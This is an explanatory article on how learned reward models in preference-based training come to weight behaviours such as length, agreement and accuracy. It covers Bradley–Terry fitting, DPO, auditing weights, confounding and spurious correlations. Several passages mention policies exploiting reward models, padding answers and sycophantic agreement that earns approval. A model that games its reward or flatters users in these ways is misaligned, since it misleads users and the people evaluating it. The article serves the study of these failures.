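# How learned reward models weight different behaviours in preference-based training

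## How comparisons between answers become a training score

A reward model is a language model adapted to read a prompt and an answer and return a single number, the score. To train a chat model, developers first have people compare a limited number of answers. The reward model learns to predict these people's choices, and the developers then train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

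Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it formally. Training uses comparisons because most readers can say which of two answers helped them more, even though nobody has a formula for a helpful answer.

A score for whole answers also implies a value for each of their properties. Here, a behaviour is any describable property that can vary between answers, such as length, agreement with the user, accuracy, refusal or the use of bullet points. The weight of a behaviour is how much the score changes when that behaviour changes and the other listed behaviours stay the same, measured on a stated set of answers. These weights result from the labels, the data, the fitting procedure and the underlying language model, rather than being specified by developers. What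 they end up tracking is an open question.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Training starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. The resulting model is called the base policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that produces the answers, and "base" means it has not yet been optimised against a reward model.

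The base policy then receives a prompt. Because the policy picks its words partly at random, the same prompt yields different answers. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's online course on RLHF uses the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". A labeller, either a person or a model standing in for one, picks the first. The prompt, the two answers and the label make up a preference pair.

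The label records only which answer the labeller preferred, not whether they liked the physics, the precision or the more serious tone. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, and Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale. But Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that developers still reduced those judgements to a binary choice before fitting the reward model. The chosen answer is also only judged better than the one beside it, so both may be wrong.

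*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, with which OpenAI set the pattern for chat models. About 40 contractors supplied the labels, and the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. To save time, the labellers ranked four to nine answers at once, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Any two labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Evaluators preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

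### From choices to a score

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. Suppose the Rayleigh answer scores 2.5 and the vague one 1.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a labeller will pick the Rayleigh answer with probability σ(1) ≈ 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

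The reward model itself is usually a copy of a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number at the end of the answer. Its parameters start out with no useful scores in them, and fitting consists of adjusting them to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair the quantity to reduce, the loss, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model already scores the chosen answer higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected answer higher by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the push to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other is nearly three times as strong. The model scores all answers with the same parameters, so a correction from the sky pair also shifts the scores of answers about tax law or gardening that resemble it in some respect. These shared parameters make the model useful for scoring answers no labeller has seen,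 and they are also how a behaviour acquires a general weight.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and neither does adding 5 to all the scores for one prompt and 20 to all the scores for another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by a fixed amount for each prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. A score of 4 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. These shifts don't affect the weight of a behaviour, because a weight is a difference between scores for the same prompt.

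### Training the policy against the score

The reward model then replaces the labeller. The policy answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the InstructGPT project, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

Developers do not simply maximise the score. The standard objective, in the notation of Halpern and colleagues, is to choose the policy π that maximises

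E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where x is a prompt and y an answer that the policy gives to it. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty: KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the base policy. The reward model learned from answers much like the base policy's own, and its scores become less reliable further away. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The constant β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β makes departures cheaper and pushes the policy harder towards high scores. (Many papers, including the one by Rafailov and colleagues, write β where 1/β stands here, so that their large β means little pressure.)

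If the policy could take any form whatever, the objective would have an exact solution:

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, they end up at 73% and 27% when β is 1, and the gap widens as β rises.

A reward model can also influence answers without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, the policy produces N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the policy. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring answers, a method called rejection sampling. Lambert says this usually involves generating 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. Both methods will select longer answers, other things being equal, if the reward model gives length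 a positive weight.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take the exact solution above and solve it for the score:

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log[π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is hard to compute because it involves a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. The remaining expression depends only on the probabilities of the two answers under the two policies. Developers can put it directly into the loss and train the policy on preference pairs as an ordinary classification problem.

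DPO uses the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities for an answer as an implicit reward, instead of fitting a separate scorer. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the Rayleigh answer and halved that of the vague one. With β at 1, the implied score gap is log 2 − log ½, about 1.39, and the implied chance that a labeller prefers the Rayleigh answer is 80%. This implicit reward has weights on length, agreement and everything else, just as an explicit reward model does.

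### Where learned reward models stand in 2026

In the 2022 recipe, a learned reward model supplied all the reward. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes three later changes. In 2024, developers added rewards that a program can check. In 2025, reasoning models made large-scale reinforcement learning the central part of the recipe. In 2026, developers trained many specialist models and merged them into one.

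Developers now tend to use a program to score answers when it can check whether they are right, for example by matching a sum or running software tests. The program gives the same result every time, uses almost no compute, and is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, but leaves open-ended helpfulness mostly to learned rewards. Written rubrics can be used for some of the tasks between these two. A rubric divides quality into explicit criteria, a language model scores the answer on each one, and a formula combines the scores. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training on checkable or rubric-graded tasks is now a standard stage. Developers can also prompt a language model to compare two whole answers, without training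 it on preference data for that purpose.

Learned rewards are still used in the part of training that shapes how a model talks to people. NVIDIA, whose reports are unusually open about this, trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) first on checkable rewards, then on software engineering, and last with RLHF to improve instruction-following, robustness and the overall quality of interaction. The form of the scorer has often changed. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used a generative reward model, which produces its judgement as text, rather than a Bradley–Terry scorer, citing evidence that generative models generalise better and are harder for the policy to exploit. The generative model still learned from human comparisons, including a public set of votes from the Arena website. The RLHF stage of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines approaches, using newly collected preference data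 and averaging scores from several rubrics.

### One number for many qualities

In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert lists what a reward model has to compress into its score: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the labeller's psychology and culture and the effects of the interface. Two answers usually differ in more than one of these, so to score one answer above the other, the reward model has to trade the qualities off against each other at some rate.

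In an invented example, a reward model adds 1.2 for getting a fact right, 0.9 for agreeing with the user and 0.4 for an extra paragraph. A short, correct answer that contradicts the user scores 1.2, so it loses to a longer, wrong answer that agrees, which scores 1.3. The labellers judged only single cases, and nobody asked them whether agreement plus a paragraph should outweigh a fact. The rate at which one behaviour offsets another came from fitting the model to their judgements, not from anyone's decision.

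When a reward is written as a formula, developers can read how much of one behaviour makes up for a lack of another. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents that write reports, adds 0.5 times the rubric score, 0.2 times a format score, 0.2 times a citation score and 0.1 times a score for the use of search. Going from the worst format to the best makes up for a loss of 0.4 on the rubric, and a developer who finds that too generous can change the weights. Even this reward is not fully written out, because the judge's reading of each criterion is learned. A learned reward model has no such formula to edit. Developers who dislike its effects sometimes add a written term, as NVIDIA did in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) with a bonus for conciseness that applies only to answers of sufficient quality. The trade-offs within a learned model have to be estimated from its scores, and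 the comparisons may not contain enough information to determine them.

### Effort, frequency or benefit

One of three simple guesses about the weights is that they follow apparent effort. A labeller with a few minutes to compare two answers can see length, headings and a thorough manner at a glance, but checking a claim takes work. If so, a padded answer should outscore a short one that is equally correct. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the common biases of preference data.

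The weight a reward model gives a behaviour may also depend on the behaviour's prevalence, which is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ in that behaviour. A dataset may contain thousands of pairs in which one answer is longer and only a few dozen in which one answer rightly refuses. If prevalence matters, adding more pairs that differ in length should raise the weight on length, even if labellers favour the longer answer at the same rate as before.

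The purpose of the training suggests that the score should measure benefit, meaning how much better off the user is afterwards, for example whether the code runs or the medical advice turns out to be correct. Labellers rarely see these outcomes, so they report approval, meaning how an answer strikes them when they read it. Sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery where accuracy or sound judgement would call for something else, can earn approval and leave the user worse off. If weights followed benefit, an unwelcome correction would score higher than a sycophantic answer.

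The guesses often lead to the same prediction, because a detailed answer can look laborious, appear in many pairs and help the user all at once. Telling them apart requires cases where their predictions differ, such as padding that doesn't help the user, or a warning that is rarely needed but very important when it is.

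## What it means for a reward model to give a behaviour a weight

Testing whether weights follow effort, frequency or benefit requires measuring them. A neural reward model may have billions of parameters, none of them labelled "length" or "agreement", so an auditor who wants to know the weight of length has to choose some answers, score them with the reward model and calculate the weight from the scores. There are several ways to do this, and they can give quite different weights for the same reward model.

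### Association, coefficient and edit

The raw association, the simplest measure, is how much the score rises, on average, as answers get longer. Calculating it requires only each answer's word count and score. But if longer answers also tend to be more accurate, the raw association counts some of accuracy's effect on the score as an effect of length.

A regression can separate the effect of length from that of accuracy, provided that someone has also rated the answers for accuracy. It fits the scores as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the behaviours included in the regression. The coefficient on length then describes how scores differ between equally accurate answers of different lengths. This coefficient can still reflect the influence of anything left out of the regression, such as tone.

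The auditor can also edit an answer, for example by adding a paragraph that repeats what is already there, and score both versions. The change in score is the effect of that edit on that answer. Estimating an overall weight requires averaging this effect over many answers. Such counterfactual pairs need no regression, but it is hard to change only one thing. An added paragraph may shift the tone or introduce an error, a problem that rewriting methods try to control.

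If the score were a weighted sum of the listed behaviours, clean edits and the regression would give the same weights. Neural reward models are more complicated than that, so the weights can differ.

### Linear reliance

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the regression coefficient a precise form, which they call linear reliance:

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[ΦR]

R is the score the reward model gives an answer. Φ is a column of numbers describing that answer, such as an accuracy rating and a word count, with one number for each behaviour on the auditor's list. E is the average over the audit distribution, the set of prompts and answers on which the auditor measures the weights.

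E[ΦR] therefore records how each behaviour varies with the score. Φᵀ is the column Φ written as a row, so ΦΦᵀ is a square table of the products of every pair of behaviours, and E[ΦΦᵀ] records how the behaviours vary with one another. The exponent −1 denotes an inverse, and multiplying E[ΦR] by the inverse of E[ΦΦᵀ] removes the part of each behaviour's association with the score that comes from the other behaviours on the list. The result, g, contains one weight per behaviour.

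Suppose a reward model computes

score = 1.0 × accuracy + 0.2 × length

with both behaviours standardised, meaning measured in standard deviations from their average. In the audit set their correlation is 0.6. An auditor who lists only length finds a weight of 1.0 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Most of this belongs to accuracy, which tends to be higher in longer answers.

With accuracy on the list as well, the entries of E[ΦR] are 1.12 for accuracy and 0.8 for length. Applying the inverse gives

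- weight of accuracy = (1.12 − 0.6 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.6²) = 1.0
- weight of length = (0.8 − 0.6 × 1.12) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.2

If the auditor instead uses answers in which accuracy and length are uncorrelated, measuring length alone also gives a weight of 0.2. The reward model is the same in all three cases. The measured weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2 because the auditor changes the list in one case and the answers in the other.

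Lamparth and colleagues stress that g depends on the reward, the feature list and the audit distribution. A claim that a reward model "gives length a weight of 0.2" is incomplete without the other behaviours on the list and the answers the auditor used.

The same caution applies to calling a behaviour spurious, which means that it predicts the labels without itself making an answer better. Lamparth and colleagues express this as a condition on data, under which a behaviour is spurious if, for a given prompt and given values of the other listed behaviours, it adds no information about an answer's true quality. Suppose that only accuracy makes answers better, but longer answers tend to be more accurate. Length then meets the condition only if accuracy is on the list, because otherwise length helps to predict quality.

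### Weights that depend on the prompt

If a reward is an exact weighted sum of the listed behaviours, g is the same on every audit set in which those behaviours can vary separately. Otherwise, a behaviour's weight can change with the context. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of conciseness. Answers can be too long or too short for any task, but the ideal answer is more concise when the task is a summary than when it is creative writing.

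Suppose z measures conciseness on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is −(z − 8)² for summaries and −(z − 4)² for stories. At z = 6, making an answer slightly more concise raises a summary's score at a rate of 4 points per unit and lowers a story's score at the same rate. An auditor who tested equal numbers of both, spread evenly around 6, would measure an average weight of zero, even though conciseness affects nearly every score. With three summaries for every story, the weight would be 2. Because an average weight can hide large effects that cancel, it is better to report weights separately for different kinds of prompt.

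Differences between prompts can also make a reward model appear to give weight to a behaviour it ignores. Suppose an easy question has answers of 100 and 200 words, which both score 1, and a hard question has answers of 300 and 400 words, which both score 3. In a regression over all four answers, the score rises by 0.8 for every 100 words, even though the longer answer to each question scores no higher than the shorter one. Subtracting 2 from both scores for the hard question would remove the apparent weight without changing any predicted choice between answers to the same question.

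Lamparth and colleagues therefore define a centred version of g, which subtracts each prompt's averages from the scores and behaviour levels, then runs the same regression. In the example, the weight of length becomes zero. The centred version fits the idea of a weight as a difference between scores for the same prompt. It is also more relevant to training, because a policy can change only its answers, not the prompts. In their tests, a published length correction that looked successful on pooled data left correlations within prompts.

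### What comparisons cannot settle

An auditor can run a finished reward model on any text, but can learn less from the labels, because different reward functions can explain the same comparisons equally well. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. A constant added to all scores for one prompt is not identifiable, but it affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

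Behaviours that always occur together are a more serious problem. Suppose that in every preference pair, the answer that cites sources is also the one with the more formal tone. A reward that adds 1 point for citations and nothing for tone predicts the same choices as one that adds 1 point for tone and nothing for citations, or half a point for each, because the labels determine only the sum of the two weights. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a method for learning how strong preferences are, makes the general point that scores are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

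The fitted network will still split the weight between citations and formality in some particular way, which depends on influences other than the labels, such as the underlying language model. An auditor can find this split by writing a formal answer without citations and scoring it. But if citations and formality also coincide perfectly in the audit set, E[ΦΦᵀ] has no inverse and g is undefined. Some behaviours are hard to separate even by editing. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, the number of exclamation marks in an answer cannot exceed its length, so that number can vary only slightly in a very short answer.

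Strong correlation is more common than perfect overlap, and it causes a milder form of the same problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar demonstrated this with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which every answer is rated for several qualities. They set the true reward to one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label training sets of 15,000 pairs of answers. The sets differed in how strongly the two qualities were correlated. They then tested the reward models trained on these sets on new pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

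As the correlation in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on these conflicting pairs fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. On new pairs that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would not have shown most of the decline. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

The relative weights of two qualities can be learned only from conflicting pairs, in which each answer is better on one quality. An answer that is better on both wins under any positive weights. When the differences in the two qualities follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% with no correlation, about 28% at 0.63 and about 14% at 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a shortage of data rather than true non-identifiability, since enough conflicting pairs would make it possible to recover the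 weights. Their reward models were small networks attached to a frozen language model, so the exact accuracies may not carry over to fully trained ones.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate what labellers value from how much attention they pay and what they choose by default. If 73% of labellers pick the accurate answer, they may all check the facts and care about them moderately, they may care a great deal but seldom check, or they may check nothing and pick the answer in the more familiar style. Training a larger reward model or collecting more labels of the same kind would not distinguish these cases. A low weight on accuracy therefore does not prove that labellers consider accuracy unimportant.

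A generative reward model, which writes out its reasons, can choose the same answer as a human for different reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared such models' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. Even strong models gave flawed critiques for 20–30% of their correct choices, for instance by focusing on a minor point and missing the main fault.

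### Why the size of the scores matters

Comparisons reveal the size of a score gap only because labellers are inconsistent. If everyone always picked the answer they valued more, the labels would show only the order of the answers, not the distances between their scores. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this for sequential decision tasks in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Under Bradley–Terry noise, the share of labellers who pick an answer reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. If people's errors follow a different pattern, the inferred order may be right but the distances wrong.

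Sometimes no set of scores fits the labellers' preferences exactly. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for each comparison. If the comparison of A with B is more common than the others, A scores higher than B. This follows from a result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), which shows that when the data break the model's assumption, fitting returns the approximation that is closest on average over the pairs in the dataset. The scores then depend partly on which answers the developers chose to compare.

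The distances between scores matter once training begins. Doubling every score doubles every weight but leaves the rankings the same, so best-of-N selection still returns the same answer. But in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β = 1, doubling a gap of 1 between two answers that were equally likely before training moves their final split from 73–27 to 88–12. Halving β instead would have the same effect.

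Developers often normalise scores to a common scale before training, which removes differences of this simple kind but leaves uneven gaps between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated a high-quality reward model as the truth and made a version of it that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave likely answers similar scores. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but spread the scores out more. The scores from all these models were on a common scale.

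Even measured by the true reward, the policy trained on the perfectly accurate model improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate ones. Their advantage was greatest early in training. With enough further training, true quality under the less accurate models levels off sooner and may decline. A reward model's ranking accuracy therefore does not show how strongly its weights will affect a policy.

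An auditor therefore cannot directly compare a weight of 0.2 in one reward model with a weight of 0.4 in another. The auditor can instead divide each weight by the typical spread of that model's scores for the same prompt, or compare the ratios between weights within each model. In the accuracy and length example, one standard deviation of accuracy counts as much as five of length, however the scores are rescaled.

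### When a weight can be read as a cause

Linear reliance is a regression coefficient, and Lamparth and colleagues state that it is not a causal effect. An auditor can edit answers to test whether a behaviour causes a change in the reward model's score. Testing whether the behaviour changes which answer people prefer is harder, because the auditor usually has only labels that someone else collected.

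Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the labels like the results of a medical trial. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, and the label is the outcome. They set out conditions that are sufficient for an association in the labels to have a causal meaning:

- Consistency: the recorded label is the choice the labeller would make when shown that prompt and those two answers.
- Unconfoundedness: nothing unrecorded influences both which texts a labeller sees and which answers that labeller prefers.
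- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Positivity fails for whole texts because most possible answers never appear in any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about features. The first, latent sufficiency, is that a limited set of features captures everything in the texts that affects the judgement. The second is that every combination of those features has some chance of occurring. The citation and tone example violates the second assumption, and an audit that leaves out a relevant behaviour violates latent sufficiency.

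Unconfoundedness often fails when the same people write the prompts and judge the answers. Arena, whose public votes NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Nano, collects preferences this way. Suppose medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon and prefer them because they are experts. The data will then link these topics with a preference for jargon. A reward model that learns this link will also favour jargon when a worried patient asks the same question. Adding more properties of the answers to the regression won't correct the error, because the error comes from who is asking.

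Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons. In the original data, labellers judged one group of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The researchers added synthetic labels for the missing combinations of prompt type and objective to control how often the two matched. The reward models received the objective as an input.

When prompt and objective always matched in training, the basic reward model predicted 64.1% of labels correctly on new matching cases but only 54.9% on mismatched ones, not far above chance. When the researchers assigned prompts at random, the figures were 60.9% and 60.0%. A more elaborate model, trained to discard information about the type of prompt, reached 61.3% on mismatched cases when 80% of the training data matched, but only 53.5% when all of it did. The better design still needed some mismatched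 examples in training.

Randomly assigning prompts to labellers removes this kind of confounding, and pairs that differ in a single behaviour help to separate correlated features. Even then, the effect of one behaviour is an average over combinations of the other features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define it as the average chance that an answer with the behaviour beats an otherwise identical answer without it. The analyst chooses how common each combination is, so a causal weight, like linear reliance, depends on the mix of cases used to measure it.

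## How fitting the comparisons sets the weights, and what frequency does

Fitting builds up the weights that an auditor measures after training, with each preference pair changing them slightly. These changes are easiest to follow in a linear reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of listed behaviours. Each weight there is a single number, and a short calculation shows how a pair changes it.

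### What one pair does to the weights

Let φ be the list of an answer's behaviours, written as numbers, and let w be the list of their weights, so that the answer's score is w · φ. For one preference pair, let Δ be the chosen answer's φ minus the rejected answer's φ. The score gap is then w · Δ, and under the Bradley–Terry model the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is p = σ(w · Δ).

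The loss for the pair is −log p. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), and the derivative of the gap with respect to the weights is Δ. Multiplying the two gives

gradient = −(1 − p) × Δ

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, so each pair changes them by

step size × (1 − p) × Δ

The difference Δ determines which weights a pair changes and in which direction. A pair raises the weight on length if the chosen answer is longer and lowers it if the chosen answer is shorter. If the two answers match on a behaviour, its entry in Δ is zero, so the pair has no direct effect on that behaviour's weight. For example, if both answers cite sources in every pair, the data provide no information about the value of citing sources, however many pairs there are.

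The factor 1 − p determines the size of the change, so the weights move most when the labeller chose an answer to which the model assigned a low probability. The factor is 0.05 when the model assigned the chosen answer a probability of 95%, 0.5 when it assigned 50%, and 0.95 when it assigned 5%.

Because p depends on the whole score gap, the weight on one behaviour affects how fast another is learned. Suppose the chosen answer is both longer and more accurate, and length alone produces a gap of 2. The model then predicts the label with 88% confidence, so updates to the accuracy weight are scaled by 0.12 instead of 0.5, and accuracy is learned more slowly.

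### A common behaviour and a rare one

Fitting is complete when the upward and downward pushes on every weight cancel over the whole dataset. This makes it possible to work out what prevalence does. (How often a word occurs in ordinary text is a separate influence, which comes from the underlying language model.)

An invented dataset contains 1,000 pairs of answers. In 900 of them, exactly one answer shows behaviour A, and labellers choose that answer 60% of the time. In another 50, exactly one answer shows behaviour B, and labellers choose that answer 90% of the time. No pair differs in both behaviours, and the remaining 50 differ in neither.

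Behaviour A wins 540 pairs and loses 360. Each win pushes its weight up by 1 − σ(w_A), and each loss pushes it down by σ(w_A). The pushes cancel when

540 × (1 − σ(w_A)) = 360 × σ(w_A)

which gives σ(w_A) = 0.6 and w_A = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The same calculation for B gives ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The number of pairs drops out, because it multiplies both sides equally. Behaviour B gets more than five times the weight of A although it appears in one eighteenth as many pairs. Doubling the number of pairs that differ in A, with the same win rate, would leave its weight at 0.41. In a linear model that is fitted to completion, the win rate sets the weight and frequency does not.

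Frequency does affect how much the model gains from learning each behaviour. With both weights at zero, the loss on every pair is ln 2, or 0.693. Learning A reduces it to 0.673 on the 900 pairs that differ in A, and learning B reduces it to 0.325 on the 50 pairs that differ in B. Averaged over all 1,000 pairs, the reduction is 0.0181 for A and 0.0184 for B, almost the same, because A's small reduction applies to many more pairs.

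This matters when fitting stops early. At the start, when every p is 0.5, the average push is 0.09 for A and 0.02 for B, so the common behaviour's weight grows faster. If each step uses the whole dataset and the step size is 1, then after ten steps A is at 0.37, more than 90% of its final weight, and B is at 0.19, less than 10% of its own. B overtakes A after about two dozen steps and takes roughly 380 to come within 10% of its final weight.

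Regularisation, which penalises large weights to discourage overfitting, has a similar effect. Suppose the developers add 0.025 × (w_A² + w_B²) to the average loss. The weight on A falls only from 0.41 to 0.33, because it is estimated from 900 pairs, while the weight on B falls from 2.20 to 0.32.

| | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differ in it | 900 | 50 |
| Win rate | 60% | 90% |
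| Weight when fully fitted | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| Average loss saved | 0.0181 | 0.0184 |
| Weight after ten steps | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Weight with the penalty | 0.33 | 0.32 |

A rare behaviour's weight is also hard to estimate from a small sample. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the weight is about 0.07 for A and 0.47 for B. With 100 pairs, only five would differ in B. There is a 59% chance that B would win all five, and then no finite weight minimises the loss, because a larger one always fits slightly better. If B won four of the five, the fitted weight would be 1.39, and if it won three, 0.41. A rare behaviour can therefore get a weight that is far too low or far too high, depending on the penalty, the stopping point and chance.

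### How irrelevant behaviours gain weight

Real answers usually differ in many behaviours, including some that do not make an answer better. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse how fitting weights these. They divide an answer's features into causal ones, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones, which don't. They assume that changing only the spurious features would never change a person's preference. Their main analysis concerns DPO, but the mathematics also applies to reward models.

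To get a formula, Moya and colleagues assume that score gaps are small. The factor 1 − σ(z) is then close to ½ − z/4, and the weights at which all pushes cancel are, for a reward model,

w = 2 Σ⁻¹ μ

Here μ is the average of Δ, the difference between chosen and rejected answers, and Σ is the average of ΔΔᵀ, a table of how the differences vary together. In the example above, the formula gives A a weight of 0.40, close to the exact 0.41. It gives B a weight of 1.6 instead of 2.20 because B's score gap is too large for the approximation to be accurate.

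With one causal feature c and one spurious feature s, the spurious weight is

w_s = 2 (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²)

The two terms in the numerator correspond to two ways a feature such as length can get a weight. The first is a mean difference, μ_s. If chosen answers are longer than rejected ones on average, length gains weight from the first step. The second, which the paper calls leakage, is correlation with a feature that matters, Σ_cs. If the longer answer in a pair also tends to be more accurate, fitting shifts some weight between length and accuracy. This can happen even when chosen and rejected answers have the same average length, although the formula then gives length a negative weight.

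According to the theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if either μ_s or Σ_cs is nonzero. Both quantities depend on the data source, not the sample size, so collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't remove the weight.

The word "generically" excludes cases in which the two terms cancel exactly. In one important case, labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on the causal features, which the reward model sees perfectly. Every push then balances at the true weights, with zero for length, and a complete fit to unlimited data recovers them. So correlation in the data does not by itself guarantee a lasting spurious weight. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues with labels of this kind, the spurious weights first overshot and then drifted down, which fits this reasoning, though after 15,000 steps they were still above the predicted level.

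The conclusion is more secure when the model measures quality imperfectly, as a network that estimates accuracy from text usually does. Suppose one answer in every pair is truly better and labellers always choose it. The network's accuracy estimate picks out the better answer 80% of the time, the longer answer is better 70% of the time, and the two signals err independently. The best possible predictor of the label then gives the accuracy estimate a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 and length a weight of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Length keeps a substantial weight even with correct labels and unlimited data, because it helps to predict the label.

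That weight does no harm while longer answers are still better 70% of the time. It causes errors when the relationship changes, for instance because the policy learns to pad its answers. Moya and colleagues tested such a change with a small neural network. Its inputs combined noisy readings of an answer's quality with a shortcut that tracked quality more closely. On test pairs in which the shortcut's spurious correlation with quality was reversed, the network chose the better answer only about 25% of the time, well below chance. Its accuracy hardly changed as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

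### Training on ties

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. They label one answer in each pair "chosen" by coin toss, then train on the ties as ordinary preference pairs, without changing the loss. An earlier method, *TODO* (2024), instead changed the preference model to allow a tie as a third outcome.

Random labels have a systematic effect as well as adding noise. Take the reward model above, with a weight of 0.85 on length, and a tie in which one answer is longer. The model gives the longer answer a 70% chance of being chosen. If the coin flip selects the longer answer, the pair raises the weight on length by 0.30 times the step size. If it selects the shorter answer, the pair lowers the weight by 0.70 times the step size. On average the weight falls by 0.20 times the step size, and it keeps falling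 until the model scores both answers equally. The pair doesn't directly change the weight on accuracy, because the two answers are equally accurate.

Moya and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, ties shrink spurious weights. In a simple case where spurious features vary equally in all directions, the weight falls at least to the fraction

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s)

of its previous size. Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ is the variance of the spurious differences in those pairs, and s is their variance in the ties. If ties make up 30% of the data and have five times the variance, the spurious weights shrink to about a third. The proof needs small score gaps, a fixed set of features, and a further condition that adding ties does not strengthen the combined pull of the two channels.

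The most realistic experiment used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose the better of two invented hotels for a user. The hotels' true value depended on price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities. Seven other details, such as street number, building age and lobby size, had no effect on value but correlated almost perfectly with it in the training data. The researchers then tested the model with that correlation kept, removed or reversed. They also trained some versions on pairs of hotels with nearly equal value, whose irrelevant details differed either a lot or a little.

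| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

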